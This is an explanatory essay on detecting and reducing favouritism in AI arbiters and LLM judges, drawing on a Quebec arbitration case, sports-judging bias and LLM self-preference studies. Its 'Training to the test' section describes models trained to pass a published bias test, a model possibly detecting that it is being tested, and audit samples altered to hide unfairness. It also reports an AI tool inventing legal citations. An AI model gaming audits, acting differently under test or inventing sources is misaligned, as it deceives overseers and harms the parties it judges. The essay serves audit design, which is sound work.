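A provider of adult accommodation and the association representing it claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments from Quebec's health authority. A human arbitrator dismissed the claim because the claimants had missed a 90-day deadline in the contract. The court found that an AI tool had invented the cases and legal commentary central to the arbitrator's reasoning. By relying on them without checking, the arbitrator had in effect let the tool make a decision that the parties had entrusted to a person of their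 choice. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

The court listed general risks of AI, including hard-to-detect biases, invented sources and loss of confidentiality, but it did not find that the AI tool had favoured the health authority. It also did not prohibit arbitrators from using AI, and an award with a minor false citation could still be upheld.

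A party who suspected hidden partiality would have a much harder case than one who found an invented citation, because anyone can check a citation in a single award. Wolters Kluwer notes that courts applying similar rules elsewhere generally require a serious defect in the procedure or a link between the defect and the outcome. In the earlier example of 10,000 disputes, the chance that the tilt had altered any given close ruling for A was 1 in 11. Statistical proof that an arbiter was partial would therefore not show that the party lost because of it. A court could still decide that nobody should have to accept a partial arbiter, whatever the effect on the result.

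Quebec's judges face stricter limits on using AI than its arbitrators do. As Saint-Arnaud (2026) reports in *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*, the province's courts adopted joint guidelines in September that allow AI for some supporting tasks but require judges to assess the evidence, reason and deliberate themselves.

### Real cases are not yet real decisions

Several of these studies used real material, but none of them measured favouritism in rulings that an AI system had issued to real parties:

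| Use | Material tested | Main result | What a field test would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing medical AI systems | Physicians' real questions | Judges raise their own answers by 1.22 places | Physicians' ratings of the same answers |
| Screening job applications | 2,245 profiles | Judges favour their own model family, by an unclear amount | The tool that wrote each application |
| Marking essays | Practice essays with human marks | Models differ greatly in strictness | Human marks and the writers' language backgrounds |
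| Moderating posts | Short test items | Earlier verdicts affect later ones | A random sample of decisions, including posts left up |
| Settling disputes | 99 real complaints | A new version raises company wins by 9 points | Drafts, final awards and the types of party |

Outside researchers can do most of the research on medical answers, because they can send questions to the same models that developers compare. Employers hold the applications and the decisions, but they usually don't know which applicants used which model, and asking might encourage applicants to lie. Schools and platforms can collect what they need by having people check a random sample.

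Arbitration proceedings are usually confidential, so only the operator can assemble the evidence. The AAA's process should produce an unusually useful record, because every case has both an AI draft and a final award by a person. If arbitrators changed the result in favour of owners in 8% of cases and in favour of contractors in 2%, the AAA would have to find out whether they were correcting a bias in the system or adding their own. It could, for example, ask other arbitrators to decide the same files without seeing the draft or the award.

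## Does measuring and publishing favouritism reduce it?

Publicity may have been enough to end one well-documented bias. In May 2007 the New York Times put Price and Wolfers's finding about NBA referees on its front page, and other newspapers, television networks and players such as LeBron James soon took it up. Pope and colleagues treated the publicity as a natural experiment. They ran the original regression on the four seasons before the news and the four seasons after it:

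| Seasons | Extra fouls per 48 minutes when the whole crew is of the other racial group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.182 | 0.062 |
| 2003–2006 | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007–2010 | −0.0002 | 0.089 |

The raw averages changed in the same way. After the publicity, the gap between white and black players' fouls no longer shrank as the number of white referees rose. It was between 0.42 and 0.48 regardless of how many referees in the crew were white.

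The evidence for the change is weaker than the evidence for the original bias. The fall of 0.230 fouls has a standard error of 0.130, so it is significant only at the 10% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from a tiny increase in bias to a fall of almost half a foul. Adding the original seasons to the "before" group gives a p-value of about 0.06, if the estimates are independent. Pope and colleagues also estimated the bias season by season and found a statistically significant break in 2007. But much of the change came from crews with no white referees, and those crews worked few games.

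The study also has no comparison group, because every referee could read the news, so anything else that changed in 2007 could explain the result. That August, the referee Tim Donaghy pleaded guilty to federal charges in a betting scandal, which may have made his colleagues more careful regardless of the research.

Pope and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Eleven of the 66 regular referees left or worked less after 2006, but they had been no more biased than the rest, and the 12 new regulars were no less biased than their colleagues. More mixed-race crews could have reduced the bias, but their share declined slightly after 2007. League administrators told the researchers by phone that they had not discussed the study with referees or changed training or incentives because of it, though this is only the league's own account. Pope and colleagues think the referees most likely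 corrected themselves once they knew about the bias. They leave open whether a private report would have worked as well.

### When figure skating hid its judges

After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union, which runs figure skating, took the opposite approach and stopped showing which judge had given which mark. This was meant to make vote trading harder, because judges couldn't check whether their partners had kept the bargain.

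Anonymity meant that Zitzewitz could no longer match marks to judges, so his 2012 study measured how much a skater gained overall from having a compatriot on the panel. This gain, which combines the compatriot's own favouritism with any traded votes, rose slightly after the reform. The union also changed other parts of the judging system, so Zitzewitz couldn't isolate the effect of anonymity, but he found no sign that it helped.

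Anonymity also stopped outside analysts from comparing a judge's marks for compatriots with the rest of the panel's marks, because they couldn't tell which marks were whose. The union ended anonymous judging in 2016, and BuzzFeed News then identified 16 judges who consistently favoured skaters from their own country. The union later gave two of them suspensions of one and two years for favouring Chinese skaters at the 2018 Winter Olympics.

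However, naming the judges hasn't ended the favouritism. Liu and Shen found their 1.73% premium in data from 2016 to 2026, when outsiders could see each judge's marks. According to Braeunig, one study found that publishing marks seemed to reduce favouritism towards compatriots in ski jumping, while another found no such effect in skating but didn't control for leniency.

How judges are selected may explain why publicity doesn't always reduce favouritism. Biased judges were less likely to be chosen for the Olympics in ski jumping, where an international body made the selection, but more likely in skating, where national federations did. A federation that wants its skaters to win can use published marks to find a judge who favours them.

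Other countermeasures in sport have a mixed record. Acrobatic gymnastics bars judges from marking compatriots in finals, but a competition with many countries may not have enough neutral judges. Larger panels dilute one judge's bias, but they cost more and are more likely to include a compatriot. Dropping extreme marks discards honest information along with the bias. Sanctions may deter favouritism, but Braeunig notes that judges who fear punishment may instead move their marks closer to their colleagues', which would make a shared bias worse.

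### What publication can change in a language model

Publishing a language model's favouritism can reduce it only if people act on the results. The developer can retrain the model, the operator can replace it, and the parties can refuse to use it. Publication is in one respect more promising here than in sport, because a single retraining can change every later decision.

But the people who choose an arbiter need a reason to want a neutral one. A company that writes arbitration clauses into its customer contracts could use a published table of biases to pick the model that most often rules for companies, much as a skating federation might pick a loyal judge. Publication is more likely to help if both sides choose the arbiter, or if an institution chooses it and would lose business over a reputation for bias.

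The warning about sanctions also applies to AI arbiters. If a developer penalises a model in training whenever its scores differ from those of other LLM judges, its measured bias relative to them will fall, but the model will also learn any bias they share.

### Training to the test

A developer can also remove a bias from the published test without removing it from the arbiter's work. Suppose an auditor publishes 500 disputes in which swapping the parties' names changes A's share of wins by 5 percentage points, and the developer trains the model on them until the gap disappears:

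| Cases | Gap before retraining | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Published test | 5 points | 0 points |
| New cases in the same format | 5 points | 3 points |
| Real disputes, rerun with the names swapped | 5 points | 4 points |

In this invented example, the model has memorised some answers and learned to ignore names in short, tidy cases. It has learned much less about long files in which the facts also reveal a party's identity. The difference could be wider if the model detects that it is being tested. Similarly, in the hiring tests described earlier, instructions against bias seemed to work only until the cases became realistic.

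The test can mislead even a developer who never trains on it. Suppose 20 candidate versions all have a true gap of 3 points, and the test measures each with an independent standard error of 1.5 points. On average, the lowest-scoring version will appear to have a gap of only 0.2 points. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the model will look nearly neutral because of luck.

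The obvious defence is to keep the test cases secret and change them regularly. An independent body could write new cases for each audit and publish them afterwards so that others can check whether they were fair. The cases can't be reused, because whoever runs the model can record them during the audit. The body should publish its method and results straight away, since keeping those secret would bring back skating's problem.

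Real decisions are a stronger check because the model made them in ordinary use, but the auditor has to choose which ones to examine. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes how a company could alter an audit sample so that it meets a fairness rule while statistical tests still can't tell it apart from the company's full data. A company that hands over its own selection of 5,000 disputes may pass an audit it would fail with a random sample.

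### Disguising who wrote the work

Removing authors' names from answers is easy, but LLM judges can still favour their own, as they did with the unlabelled medical answers. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, also tried disguising the writing. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each then judged pairs in which its own answer was wrong and another model's was right.

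When another model replaced two words in a judge's answer with synonyms, the judge recognised the answer as its own less often and chose the correct answer more often. The same edits had less effect when judges compared two other models' answers, and human raters found the original and edited versions equally good. This suggests that the synonyms didn't simply make the answers worse.

Self-preference increased under a more thorough disguise, in which each judge rewrote the competing answer in its own style so that both answers sounded like the judge's. Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that, with no difference in style left, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. Some of this may not be favouritism, since a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one will vote for it whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues found that this kind of error accounted for most of the apparent self-preference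 in their data. Hiding authorship can't fix such errors, though using a more accurate judge might.

### Separate criteria and swapped answers

Breaking a judgment into parts reduces the influence of a general impression. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had judges compare answers on separate criteria, such as accuracy and logic. They measured self-preference only on pairs that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored as almost equal in quality. They took the judge's rate of choosing its own answer and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs it hadn't written.

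Across the four judges Yang and colleagues tested, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still tell good answers from bad ones about as well as before. The average depends heavily on one judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. Based on the published figures, the average fall for the other three was less than 20%. The four also had the highest self-preference scores of 20 judges, so part of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of scores picked for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. The method costs more to run, and the study did not separate self-preference from family preference.

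Showing the answers in both orders removes any advantage from being read first, but it doesn't remove favour towards a party. Soumik tested it in combination with scoring criteria and step-by-step reasoning. These are the judges' rates of agreement with the human verdicts in MT-Bench and with the correct answers in LLMBar:

| Judge | MT-Bench, before | MT-Bench, after | LLMBar, before | LLMBar, after |
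|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

The losses on LLMBar probably come mostly from counting inconsistent verdicts as ties, which are always wrong there. An arbiter that must name a winner could send those cases to a person instead. The combined method also takes twice as many calls to the model, and it barely changed the judges' preference for headings and lists. On Soumik's scale from −1 to 1, that preference went from 0.68 to 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Step-by-step reasoning alone did better, lowering the two scores to 0.49 and 0.60. All of these models are now old, so an operator should test its own judge before adopting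 either method.

### Panels, corrections and retraining

A panel with one judge from each model family spreads favouritism across the families but does not always cancel it out. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol's rank bias was 2.94 places and Qwen 3.8 27B's was 0.32. When the rankings of all eight judges are averaged, Sol's bias still improves its own average rank by 0.37 of a place, while Qwen's improves its own by only 0.04. A new developer with no judge on the panel gets no such advantage.

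Excluding judges from assessing their own family's work is a better remedy, but it has a drawback that Braeunig describes in sport. If the excluded judge is stricter than the others, its family's work has an advantage because only the more lenient judges score it. The operator therefore has to correct for strictness before comparing scores.

Balancing model families does even less to reduce errors that all the judges share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. On one of Kohli's tasks, the panel's majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member was right 84.2% of the time. Established vote-weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that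 of independent judges, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

An operator can also estimate the favouritism and subtract it from the scores. This works on average if the estimate is right, but favouritism can vary from case to case. Suppose a judge adds 4 points to A's essays on literature and none to A's essays on science, and A writes equal numbers of each. Subtracting the average of 2 points leaves A's literature essays 2 points too high and its science essays 2 points too low. In sport, judges may inflate their marks further once they know about the correction. A language model probably won't do that by itself, but its next version may need a different correction.

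Retraining could remove the cause, but there is little evidence from actual arbiters. Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, studied how a small research model linked occupations to men or women. Using a version from earlier in training improved their measure of fairness by 92.5% and lowered accuracy on a separate language test by 1.7%. That is a good trade-off on those two tests, but the model wasn't judging anyone. Patel and colleagues also found that biases can appear suddenly during training and don't always follow ordinary measures of performance. Bone and colleagues' hiring models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training, so a retrained arbiter needs a new audit for every group, including those it treated fairly before.

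### What an outside auditor needs

An auditor can learn a lot about a model by sending it cases. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tested a way to audit a toxic-comment classifier using only its scores. The researchers had deliberately given the classifier a racial bias, and it always gave the same comment the same score. A commercial arbiter is harder to audit this way because its answers to the same case vary, its operator may update it at any time, and its instructions are usually private. To audit one properly, an outsider needs four things from the operator.

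The decision log should hold everything the model received, including the operator's instructions, along with the verdict, any human changes and the type of each party. It should cover every decision, so that the auditor can draw a random sample from all of them, including those nobody appealed.

An operator that uses several models should assign cases to them at random. If one model gets the weakest claims from small sellers, it will seem biased against those sellers. An operator with only one model could send a small random share of cases to a second model or to people.

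The log should identify the exact version of the model and instructions used for each decision. The operator also has to keep old versions available, or arrange for the developer to do so.

An auditor with the right to rerun cases can swap names, delete a follower count or reverse the order of the arguments. The auditor should first rerun some logged cases unchanged. If the verdicts differ from the log more often than repeated runs differ from each other, the operator may have supplied a different model for the audit.

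Operators have legitimate reasons to resist some of this, because case files contain private information and an outsider can build a copy of a model with enough queries. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) addresses this conflict and considers owners who try to hide unfair treatment. A reasonable compromise is to let the auditor choose the cases and the changes, but run them on the operator's computers and limit the number of queries.

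### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring these things. Its high-risk systems include those that mark students' work, screen job applicants, or help courts and alternative dispute resolution bodies apply the law to facts. Dussert explains that these systems will need risk management throughout their lifetime, measures against bias, transparency and human oversight. Article 12 also requires them to record events automatically, and companies must keep these logs for at least six months. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Dussert reported in May that the EU was postponing them to 2 December 2027, subject to formal adoption.

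The Act gives most access to public authorities. Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for a technical test of a high-risk system if its documents aren't enough to determine whether someone broke the law. This is the closest the Act comes to a right to rerun cases, but researchers and losing parties can't use it directly. The Act doesn't require random assignment, and its high-risk list doesn't cover ordinary content moderation or the ranking of AI models.

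For content moderation, the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks. Platforms also have to send their reasons for removing or restricting content to a public database. The database leaves out posts that a platform reviewed and left up, so it can't show by itself whether a moderator is more lenient towards one group. New York City's rules on hiring tools require a yearly independent audit but don't make the underlying decisions public.

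Arbitration rules don't appear to require any of the four things. Parties who use the AAA's AI Arbitrator have no evident right to see its bias evaluation results broken down by type of party, or to have a case rerun. They could write these rights into their contract, for example by naming a model version and an auditor who may rerun past cases with the names removed. In consumer disputes the company usually drafts the contract, so the arbitration institution would have to make these rights a condition of taking the case.
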